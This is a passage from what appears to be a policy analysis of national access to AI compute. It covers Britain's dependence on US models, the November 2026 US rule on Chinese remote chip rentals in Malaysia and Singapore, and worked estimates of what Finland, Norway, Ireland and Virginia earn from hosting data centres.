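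Promoting exports of American models suits both governments as long as Washington wants to sell them, but an informal memorandum gives Britain no way to insist on deliveries if Washington decides not to. The two governments have also struggled to complete the deal. Talks restarted in February 2026 after a break, and in late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial. The governments had not resolved their disagreements over Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology companies.

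OpenAI's part of the announcements was Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. Its sites were to include Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of (consider renting) up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, possibly rising to 31,000 later. If all 31,000 were Nvidia's GB300s, they would equal about 78,000 H100s, which is 8 per cent of Abilene or a third of the first two Stargate buildings in Abu Dhabi. The full project would have been useful for inference but small for frontier training.

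In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, saying it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) says the regulatory complaint was about Britain's copyright rules for AI and that OpenAI gave no timeline. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, as Bloomberg reports that it was cutting back ambitious spending plans before going public.

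Three months later, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before it announced the project. OpenAI had invested little in Britain and could set the terms on which it might return. The pause put more pressure on the government, which had made the project part of its plans for the north-east, than on OpenAI.

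Other projects have also had trouble. Britain's biggest planned AI supercomputer may not get enough power until the 2030s (Euronews, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s*, 2026). Microsoft has withdrawn from a delayed Nscale data centre in Loughton, Essex, where it would have been the main tenant (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*). The government still has no plans to slow AI data centre construction, and the growth minister calls data centres "essential infrastructure" (Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, 2026).

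### Whether Britain needs more chips

The best argument for more domestic compute is that it could keep services running during a shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend national control of inference and a reserve of open-weight models, which both require chips, though not necessarily many. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes in Moonshot's storage format, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips can hold one copy. A machine the size of Isambard-AI could hold about 300 copies, or fewer in practice, because the chips also need memory for users' requests. That could support a reduced service for the most important public bodies, if the government were willing to interrupt the research the machine was built for.

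The fallback would be a Chinese model, and the institute's tests show that it would be weaker than the American ones. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot published the weights under a custom licence, so a government would have to check that its use complied.

Building enough capacity to train a British frontier model is much harder to justify. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier training multiplies by two to three and a half each year. If that trend continued, training a frontier model at a site that had waited four years for power would cost 16 to 150 times as much as when the site was planned. They conclude that most states cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

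Britain's military cooperation with the United States doesn't guarantee it early access to AI models, although people who favour its present approach can say that it already gets what it needs through skill and friendship. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists four strategies for middle powers: aligning with an AI superpower, specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other countries and using a mixture of suppliers. Britain has pursued alignment further than most. In September 2026 the British and American defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, which Business Quarter covered in *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The day after that report appeared, Politico revealed that the White House wanted new models kept from British testers.

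The argument that Britain does not need its own chips and the argument that it should build more data centres also address different losses. More data centres would not have got Mythos 5.1 to the institute in September, because the US government was withholding the model from every foreign body. Better relations with the US government might have secured access. In June, a hospital that had lost Fable could have used an open-weight model on British chips, but the institute's testing agreements did not help the hospital.

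### The December warning about encryption

The alliance faced a test on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, briefed journalists. The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

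Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat. He would not name the algorithms. The centre kept its timetable, which requires organisations to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) by the end of 2030. But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move immediately.

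Britain therefore knew more than countries that had only the public statement. It could tell its own companies that the danger was real and distinguish it from a theoretical attack Anthropic had published that Monday. The information came through an intelligence relationship decades older than any AI data centre, and nothing in Martin's account suggests that the institute's agreements with developers played a part.

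But the NSA decided what to pass on and when. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA". The warning Britain received was enough to start replacing vulnerable encryption. It did not give Britain the model that found the weakness, which could have been used to search British systems for other weaknesses.

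## Malaysia and Singapore: hosting chips that foreign developers use

The dispute in Malaysia and Singapore has been over who may use American chips, whereas Britain had difficulty getting permission to use American models. Chinese developers rented chips in the two countries that US law barred from export to China, until a US rule of 19 November 2026 required a licence for large rentals of this kind. Although the developers and many of the data centres were not American, American companies had designed the chips.

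### Why the data centres went to Johor

Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and rationed new capacity when approvals resumed in 2022. By 2024 it had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Much of the demand it turned away went to Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. Data takes less than half a millisecond to travel through optical fibre from Singapore to a site 40 kilometres away and back, so Johor could serve Singapore's customers almost as well as Singapore could. Johor's capacity, including planned sites, grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over a gigawatt in 2024.

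Malaysia as a whole has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE works out at $37.9 billion per gigawatt, so that sum would buy about 2.6 gigawatts of similar AI data centres. This is only a rough guide to scale, because some of the money is for ordinary cloud services, tenants may pay for their chips separately, and Richardson and colleagues found a high rate of delayed and cancelled projects in Malaysia. But investment was still booming when the US rule arrived. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 at 123.5 billion ringgit, or roughly $30 billion.

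The company that owns a data centre in Johor is often not the one that uses its chips. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report about a site owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. A company called Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models. American cloud companies, including Amazon, also have sites in Malaysia, but Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's rental market for computing power, according to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*.

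### How a Chinese developer could use chips it could not import

A Chinese developer that wants Nvidia's best chips in China needs a US licence, which it is very unlikely to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed licensing policy in January for some older chips, such as the H200, but not for the newer Blackwell generation.

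Chinese companies also needed a licence to buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary, because since 2023 the United States has applied its chip controls to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips are going. Some companies may have thought this requirement lapsed in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the January 2025 framework. Quartz (2026) reports that this raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the requirement predated the framework and still applied.

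A developer in Beijing could legally rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence if a Malaysian or Singaporean company owned them and they stayed where they were. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to old BIS advisory opinions that treated computing power supplied over a network as outside the export regulations. Those opinions also cast doubt on the June order.

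To train a model this way, the developer's engineers connect to the cluster from China, upload their data and start the run. Copying the finished model back to China takes minutes. The developer can then run the model on whatever chips it has at home, or publish it. It can also rent more chips in Johor to serve users outside China.

The 2025 framework's control on model weights is gone, so a developer that finishes a training run abroad can take the weights home. The United States now tries to stop such runs by restricting chip rentals.

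### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates a worldwide licence requirement that depends on who uses the chips, and a country-based one that applies to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

The bureau issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule that others wrote. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of helping Chinese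 firms get round the chip controls.

The worldwide requirement works as follows:

1. It covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that putting a US chip into a foreign-made server does not take it outside the rule, however small the American share of the server's value.
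2. The customers it concerns are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is by far the most important of these. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.
3. The computing power must exceed 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure that the 2025 framework used for its caps. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together.
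4. Anyone who exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve such customers above that level. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after its chips have arrived, the owner or operator needs the licence.
5. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they face future export restrictions.

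The bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses videos for social media users. The exemption could matter in Johor, where ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, has been one of the biggest tenants.

The threshold is very low for training. At about 15,800 points per H100,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100-equivalents,

or about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the ratio of chips to power in Abu Dhabi, those 200 chips would use about 0.4 megawatts. Garcia Herrero is therefore right that the rule covers almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers. If 760 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their full speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

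The same number of chips could still support a modest inference service. At 18 H100s per copy of Kimi K3, 760 H100s could hold at most about 40 copies. Moonshot could in theory rent that many chips without the data centre needing a licence for the tenant. It could not avoid the limit by training across several small rented sites, because the chips would have to work as one system and the sites would then count together.

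The country requirement is broader in one respect, since it applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. The bureau says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. American companies are exempt from this requirement when they bring chips into those countries, although their suppliers must send the US government monthly reports. The rule on Chinese tenants still applies to American companies.

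| Case | Is a licence needed under the new rule? |
| --- | --- |
| A Malaysian cloud company imports Nvidia chips for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| Amazon imports chips to its own Malaysian site for customers from outside China | No, but monthly reports |
| Amazon imports chips to any country to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba | Yes, because of the customer |
| A French cloud company imports chips to France for French customers | No |
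| A Malaysian bank runs Kimi K3 on chips already installed in Johor | No |

The bureau also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system. Import restrictions could hurt Malaysian businesses unconnected to chips, such as furniture makers, so the government has reasons beyond its data centres to enforce the rule.

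The rule may also hamper a host that wants to design its own chips. It leaves chip designers in the five countries fewer ways to show a manufacturer that an advanced chip isn't a restricted AI chip. Garcia Herrero concludes that manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung will need licences for chips designed in Southeast Asia's four listed countries.

### The first three weeks

Chip suppliers became stricter than the law. Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A week after the rule took effect, Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relayed a CNBC report that sellers would not supply neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips,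 if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. The allowance of 760 H100s is useless to an operator that depends on those sellers. A supplier has little to gain from a small Chinese tenant in Johor and could lose a lot if it misjudges who owns the tenant.

Operators then began looking for other customers. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute saying that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". Falling rents help anyone else who wants chips in the region, including local universities and companies, but hurt owners who borrowed expecting rent from Chinese customers.

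AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Delayed business may return if the bureau grants licences, so the figure does not yet measure operators' losses. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, says that shares in MN Holdings, a contractor to the industry, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November. Mustaffa reports that lenders were reassessing the risks of projects in Johor.

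The Chinese developers lose computing time. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This secondhand estimate describes the worst case. A licence for some of the capacity would shorten the delay, as would illegally supplied chips. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. It also thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training home and keep inference abroad.

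But if the estimate is roughly right, Southeast Asian hosts had something that one of China's leading developers badly needed. A host could in principle have asked for a great deal in return, such as early access to models, guaranteed service or a Chinese research laboratory. It would have had to ask before November, because the United States can now refuse the licence even if the host and the developer reach a deal.

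### What the hosts decided and what they received

Malaysia approved the sites for its data centres and connected them to the grid. In July 2025 it introduced a new electricity tariff that raised bills for large data centres. The industry kept growing, so the tariff was a successful use of a host's power over grid connections, which are scarce and which developers can't move to their home countries.

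Malaysia mostly adjusted to American policy on the use of chips. Also in July 2025, it began to require permits for exporting or transshipping high-performance US AI chips. The permits addressed smuggling but not remote use of chips that stayed in Malaysia, such as by a tenant in Beijing. On 12 November 2026, with the Megaspeed case in the news, the trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The United States issued its rule four days later.

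The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with US AI chip rules. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) adds that analysts expected closer scrutiny of chips to slow the industry. By 24 November the Malaysian authorities were advising operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This went further than asking operators to follow US law, because it asked them to turn away companies that Malaysia itself had not accused of anything.

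There is little sign that either country received anything in return. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that exempted some Malaysian goods from US tariffs, and in it Malaysia promised to align with American export controls. A year later, Malaysia was on the list of five anyway. Singapore is also on the list, although it charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and it lets US warships use its naval base.

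The rule gives Malaysian and Singaporean companies neither a chip quota nor an exemption like the one for American companies. Approved companies in the UAE had won such an exemption in July 2026, before the campus there was running, whereas Malaysia had spent five years building a large industry. If the United States had treated countries according to how much they hosted, Malaysia should have had better terms than the UAE. Malaysia's large rental market probably hurt it, because much of the demand came from Chinese tenants, whom Washington saw as the danger.

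Malaysia may still win concessions. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the UAE waited five months after its agreement for its first licences. Malaysia could offer the monitoring law in exchange for an exemption for trusted local companies. That would improve on the position in November 2026, but would restore only part of the access Malaysian companies had from May 2025 until then. During that period, they could buy chips without a licence unless a Chinese company was behind the purchase.

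Under the present terms, American companies can bring chips into Johor more easily than Malaysian companies can, so they are likely to take over some of the space that Chinese tenants leave. Harithas expected the 2025 caps to have a similar effect. If American companies ran more of the data centers, more operators would be subject to US law, and the US could more easily enforce an order to cut off a customer.

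Hosting brought no special access to American models either, since customers in both countries lost Fable 5 in June like everyone else.

### Chinese models on American chips

Malaysia and Singapore have a wider choice of models than the fight over tenants suggests. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) shows that Chinese models already run widely on American hardware outside China. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The American companies Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes materials that help customers run them on its chips.

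Bresnick sees this as a problem for the United States. The US government wants American chips to spread abroad together with American models, but the chips also help Chinese developers gain users, revenue and influence. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign data centres, so without American hardware its models would have spread more slowly.

The same facts are an advantage for a host country. A Malaysian company with a few dozen Nvidia chips can run an open-weight Chinese model alongside an American service, even though neither model was trained in Malaysia. The company would still have the Chinese model after another American shutdown. Running that model on its own chips also keeps its data in Malaysia, which Amazon's global service for Fable 5 did not promise.

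The November rule does not appear to restrict this use. The licence requirement depends on whether a Chinese company gets the computing power, and a bank in Kuala Lumpur that runs Kimi K3 uses that power itself. The position is less certain for providers that work more closely with Kimi's developer, Moonshot, because the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. That might include a service that a Malaysian data centre runs on Moonshot's behalf. A provider that only pays Moonshot a licence fee has a better case for being exempt, though a cautious chip seller may treat both the same.

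Nearby chips make local inference easier, but they are not necessary for access. A customer in a country with no AI data centres can use DeepSeek's model over the internet through any of those 16 providers. Malaysia's data centres give it the ability to run such a model under its own law, which takes only a small fraction of Johor's capacity. A new Malaysian buyer of Nvidia chips now needs an American licence even for this purpose, so until the licence was granted, a local service would have to use chips already installed or rent from an exempt American company.

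The supply of good new open-weight models is also less secure than the right to run existing ones. China has drafted export controls that could cover some future models, and the American rule may slow the developers a host would rely on instead of American suppliers. Moonshot, for example, could no longer train on chips in places like Johor. If, partly for that reason, it does go a year or more between major releases, a Malaysian ministry that kept Kimi K3 as its reserve could wait that long for a successor.

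## Norway, Finland and Ireland: what a host earns

Hosting gave Malaysia and Singapore no special access to models, but their landlords, contractors and power companies made money from it. Income is also the easiest return for a government to explain to voters. In September 2026, Google (2026) said it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland during 2027 and 2028, its largest single investment in Europe. Some of that money will go to Finnish electricians, but much of it will presumably be spent on chips made in Asia.

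The table separates the sums that investors and governments like to quote from the income that stays in the host country.

| Channel | What announcements usually count | What the host keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | The whole cost of the project | Local wages and contractors' profits, for a few years |
| Permanent jobs | Jobs "supported", including those in shops and at suppliers | Pay above what the same people would have earned elsewhere |
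| Electricity | The full power bill | The price, less imported fuel and what other buyers would have paid |
| Property tax | Tax on the full value | Tax after exemptions |
| Corporate tax | Everything the company pays in the country | Tax on the profit it books for the site |
| Grid investment | New lines and substations | Capacity that others can use, less the costs other customers bear |
| Local suppliers | The number or value of contracts | The suppliers' own wages and profits, after imported parts |
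| Spillovers | Training schemes and research grants | Skills and firms that would not otherwise exist |

### A 1-gigawatt site

Consider a site with 1,000 megawatts of computing power. Cooling and other overhead add 20 per cent, and the site runs at 80 per cent of its maximum over the year. Its electricity use is

1,000 MW × 1.2 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.4 million megawatt-hours,

or 8.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). At $50 per megawatt-hour, the bill is about $420 million a year. The overhead is realistic for a new site. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, cite International Energy Agency figures of 14 per cent for the largest operators and 41 per cent for the average data centre.

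Building and equipping the site costs far more than its electricity. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Stargate UAE, which has the same computing power, at about $38 billion. Spread over five years, a common working life for AI chips, that is $7.6 billion a year, or 18 times the electricity bill.

Any estimate of how much of this reaches the host depends on assumptions, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose $28 billion goes on imported chips, servers and networking equipment, and the other $10 billion on buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. If local firms and workers receive 40 per cent of that $10 billion, the country gets $4 billion during construction.

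Once the site is running, the host's largest source of income is the $420 million paid for electricity. Syed and colleagues cite an American-backed investment in Africa that created roughly 100 direct jobs with 31.3 megawatts of capacity, or about three jobs per megawatt. A very large campus should need fewer per megawatt, so the example assumes 1,000 workers earning $80,000 each, or $80 million in total. A 1 per cent property tax on the $10 billion brings in $100 million.

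Corporate tax brings in very little if a foreign parent owns the site and pays a local subsidiary to run it. Suppose the subsidiary has costs of $600 million a year and receives those costs plus 5 per cent. Its taxable profit is $30 million, and a 20 per cent tax yields $6 million. The host's annual income is then

$420 million + $80 million + $100 million + $6 million = $606 million.

Over five years the operator spends about $41 billion, of which the host receives about $7 billion, or 17 per cent. Construction accounts for $4 billion of the host's share, so more than half of it comes before the site opens.

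Even this figure overstates the gain, because it includes everything the site pays for electricity. If other customers would have bought the same power at $40 per megawatt-hour, the site adds only $10 per megawatt-hour, or $84 million a year. The annual gain then falls from $606 million to $270 million.

### Price, tax and ownership of the chips

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out construction and counts electricity at its full price, so the first row matches the $606 million figure above.

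| Case | Income that stays in the host country, per year |
| --- | --- |
| Foreign owner, electricity at $50 per MWh | $610 million |
| Electricity at $30 | $440 million |
| Electricity at $80 | $860 million |
| No property tax | $510 million |
| Property tax on the chips too, at half their original price | $750 million |
| An electricity tax of $20 per MWh | $770 million |
| Foreign owner books a profit of 10 per cent of the capital cost in the host country | $1.4 billion |
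| Host company owns the site and makes that profit | $4.4 billion |
| The same, with 70 per cent of the cost borrowed abroad at 7 per cent interest | $2.5 billion |
| Host company owns the site and loses 5 per cent of the capital cost | –$1.3 billion |

Ownership matters far more than anything else in the table. A country whose companies own the chips can earn several times as much as one that supplies land and power, but it also takes on the risk. Chips can lose value quickly, as the fall in rents for Asian data centres after the November 2026 chip rule showed. If the $38 billion could have earned 7 per cent elsewhere, a 10 per cent profit leaves the owner only $1.1 billion a year better off.

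A higher electricity price can also hurt the host, since its own households and factories may have to pay it. The host can instead tax only the electricity that data centres use. Finland's standard electricity tax is about €22 per megawatt-hour and its reduced industrial rate is close to zero, a difference worth about €185 million a year on 8.4 TWh. The Finnish government announced in 2025 that data centres would lose the reduced rate.

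### Google's plans in Finland

Google has run a data centre in a former paper mill at Hamina, on Finland's south coast, since it bought the site in 2009. By May 2024 it had invested €3.5 billion there and announced another €1 billion, according to Business Finland's *Google announced an expansion of its Hamina data center* (2024). The new plan expands Hamina and adds sites at Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala, all much further north.

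Google expects construction to add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finnish GDP and to support more than 37,000 jobs, about 16,000 of them in construction. Two years at that rate come to €7.2 billion, or 55 per cent of the planned €13 billion investment. In the 1-gigawatt example, only 11 per cent of the capital cost goes to local firms and workers. Google's figure appears to also include suppliers and the spending of their workers, and power and grid works have a higher local share than chips. But 55 per cent still looks high unless chips are a small part of the investment, which Google did not break down.

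The long-term claim is 7,000 jobs a year at wages 24 per cent above the Finnish median. That total includes jobs at suppliers, shops and restaurants, and Google did not say how many people will work at the sites. Such estimates also tend to count every job as new, although many of the electricians and engineers would have found other work.

Stanciuc (2026) complains in *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* that Google gave no figure for the power its sites will use. Two rough estimates are possible. The investment is worth $15.1 billion, which would equip about 400 megawatts at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt. Google has also agreed to buy up to half the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant, or about 4 TWh a year, which would supply about 480 megawatts of computing on the assumptions above. The sites could well be larger, because Google designs its own chips and probably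 pays less for them than Nvidia's customers do.

The nuclear deal brought Finnish owners a quick gain. Lehto reports in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power* that shares in Fortum, which runs Loviisa, rose 15.5 per cent on the news. The Finnish state owns just over half of Fortum, so about half of that increase went to the public. The companies also agreed to explore new power plants together, and the prospect of those plants may explain part of the rise.

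The evidence for wider benefits is thinner. Google says it worked with more than 600 Finnish suppliers at Hamina from 2023 to 2025, including Nokia and the telecoms company Elisa, but does not say how much it paid them. It has set aside €31 million for the four communities over four years, including €10 million for research and innovation. That is about 0.25 per cent of the investment. LUMI, the public supercomputer already in Kajaani, is probably worth more to university researchers because they can apply for time on it.

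### Norway's cheap power and its rival users

Norway earns more than most hosts from each unit of electricity it sells. Most of its power comes from hydropower, which needs no fuel. Public bodies own about 90% of hydropower capacity, and the state levies a special tax on hydropower profits on top of ordinary corporate tax. If a data centre pays a good price, most of the profit from the electricity stays in Norway.

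Sellers of electricity are least likely to get a good price where data centres are most useful to the power system. Northern Norway often produces more electricity than it can use or send south, so prices there are low. A new customer there displaces fewer others than one in the south, which has cables to Britain, Germany and Denmark. The head of Finland's grid company, Fingrid, made a similar argument for Google's northern sites, which are close to plentiful generation and strong grid connections.

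The largest AI project in Norway's north is at Kvandal, near Narvik. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced it in July 2025 as an equal joint venture called Stargate Norway. They planned 230 megawatts of capacity at first and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as the first customer. That September, Microsoft signed a contract worth $6.2 billion over about five years for capacity at Narvik. As originally set up, the venture gave a Norwegian company half the risk and a claim on half the profit from the chips, which ordinary hosts do not have.

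In the south, TikTok's data centre near Hamar became a well-known example of a data centre displacing another electricity user. In March 2023 the ammunition maker Nammo, which was trying to increase production for Ukraine, told the Financial Times that it could not expand its plant because the data centre was using the spare electricity. The local grid company confirmed that it had promised the available capacity to the data centre because it had asked first. National accounts would include the data centre's electricity purchases but not the value of the shells Nammo was unable to make.

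### Ireland's electricity and its tax receipts

Ireland has the best official record of what data centres consume. Its Central Statistics Office takes the figures from electricity meters, not companies' estimates. Data centres used 5 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024, when they used more than all its urban homes combined. Their 2024 total was about 7 TWh, less than a single site like the one in the example would use.

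Much of the money Ireland receives for this electricity goes abroad to buy gas, which generates a large share of its power and is mostly imported. Hosting also creates few jobs. A 2018 study for IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investors, estimated that construction and operation together employed about 5,700 people, about 1,800 of whom worked for the operators. The agency had an interest in a high figure and the study is old, but even several times that number would be a small share of Ireland's workforce of well over two million.

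Ireland collected €23.8 billion in corporate tax in 2023, and ten corporate groups, several of them American technology companies, paid 52 per cent of it. American groups pay so much in Ireland mainly because they book sales and hold intellectual property there. The tax authority doesn't record which activity earned each company's profit, so its figures can't show how much of the tax came from hosting.

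In 2018 Apple abandoned a proposed €850 million data centre at Athenry in the west of Ireland after years of planning disputes, and it built one in Denmark. It remained one of Ireland's largest taxpayers, and Denmark did not get a comparable windfall. Apple stayed in Ireland without a data centre there, though data centres may help to keep some other technology companies in the country, as their defenders argue.

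### What Virginia's auditors found

Virginia has more data centres than any other American state. In December 2024 its legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, published a study of them, *Data Centers in Virginia*. The auditors modelled the industry's effect on the state economy, examined tax records and commissioned a separate study of the grid. The audit predates the largest AI sites, but it remains an important benchmark because the commission had no commercial interest in the industry.

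The industry supported 74,000 jobs and added $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's GDP, counting suppliers and workers' spending. Most of the benefit came from construction. About 1,500 people might work on a typical building at the peak of construction, but only about 50 would work there once it opened.

A few local governments earned substantial revenue from data centres. In the five established data-centre areas the commission examined, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent. Virginia's localities can tax computer equipment as well as buildings, which is unusual internationally and helps explain the highest share.

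The state itself gave up $928 million in sales tax on the industry's equipment in the 2023 financial year. The commission estimated that the exemption returned 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it cost. A state can lose revenue while its residents gain income, and the commission rated the exemption's economic benefits as moderate compared with those of other incentives. In 2019 it had estimated that about 90 per cent of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. If that is right, a state that abolished the exemption would lose much of the industry to neighbours that kept theirs. When many places compete this way, companies get most of the value of the tax breaks.

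### Whether training brings in more than inference

None of this evidence gives a host much reason to prefer training to inference. A megawatt of training needs about the same building, cooling and security staff as a megawatt of inference. Neither property tax nor the price of power depends on what the chips compute.

Training may use more electricity because it can run day and night, whereas demand for inference falls when customers sleep. If the gigawatt site in the example ran inference at 60 per cent of its maximum instead of 80, it would use 6.3 TWh and the host would receive $315 million for electricity instead of $420 million. Operators can fill quiet hours with other work, so the difference may be much smaller. Training also creates problems for the grid, since thousands of linked chips can start and stop together, suddenly changing demand.

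The greater difference between hosting training and hosting inference is competition. Training can take place almost anywhere, so its host can charge less for its location than a host of inference near large markets. Inference can also help local firms. Google says its Hamina cloud region provides fast services to Nokia, Elisa and the city of Hamina, but doesn't say how much of that is AI. For the new sites, it lists Gemini, Search, Maps and YouTube, and doesn't mention training.

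The best reason to expect a country to gain more from hosting training would be research skills, but the people who design a training run, such as Google DeepMind's researchers in London, don't need to live near the chips. A government that wants those skills would do better to attract an AI laboratory.

### Higher bills, water and emissions

A large new customer can raise other people's electricity bills by using the cheapest power, which pushes up the market price, and by requiring new lines and power stations whose cost the grid company spreads over everyone. Virginia's auditors found that data centres were paying their fair share under current rates, but still expected the industry's growth to add between $14 and $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

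Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, has said of Google's project that "there is enough electricity" and that the company is committed to keeping prices under control. Google responds to concern about supply by saying that it brings its own electricity. *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* (Frances and Vens, 2026) describes Loviisa as the company's first agreement to extend a nuclear plant's life and raise its output. Google has also contracted a total of 629 megawatts of new wind power and a 94-megawatt battery near Kajaani.

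The wind farms and the battery add to the grid, but the nuclear agreement is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) quotes the announcement as saying that the plant could not have run beyond 2030 without the deal. Google's own text says only that the plant could not continue without an investment programme, which the deal supports. Fortum applied for a licence to run Loviisa until 2050 and received it in February 2023, more than three years before the deal, so the plant might well have stayed open anyway. In that case, Google will be using power that would otherwise have gone to other Finnish customers.

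Other hosts have run short of grid connections. Denmark has paused new ones, as Stanciuc notes, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting data centres around Dublin for several years. When connections are this scarce, adding another data centre means that a factory or housing estate has to wait.

Water use depends mainly on the cooling system. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 chips with 1.31 megawatts of computing power, using published equipment data and national averages. With evaporative cooling, the cluster would use 34.3 million litres a year in the UAE and 13.7 million in Kenya. Immersion cooling, which submerges the equipment in a liquid that carries away heat, would cut the UAE figure by 98 per cent. They give a range of 1.8 to 3 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing for evaporative cooling. At those rates, the gigawatt site would use 13 to 21 billion litres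 a year.

Water use is a serious problem in a desert and a smaller one in the Nordic countries. Google cools its data centre in Hamina, Finland, with seawater, and has designed the site's heat-recovery system to meet 80 per cent of the local district heating network's annual demand. Virginia's auditors found that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more.

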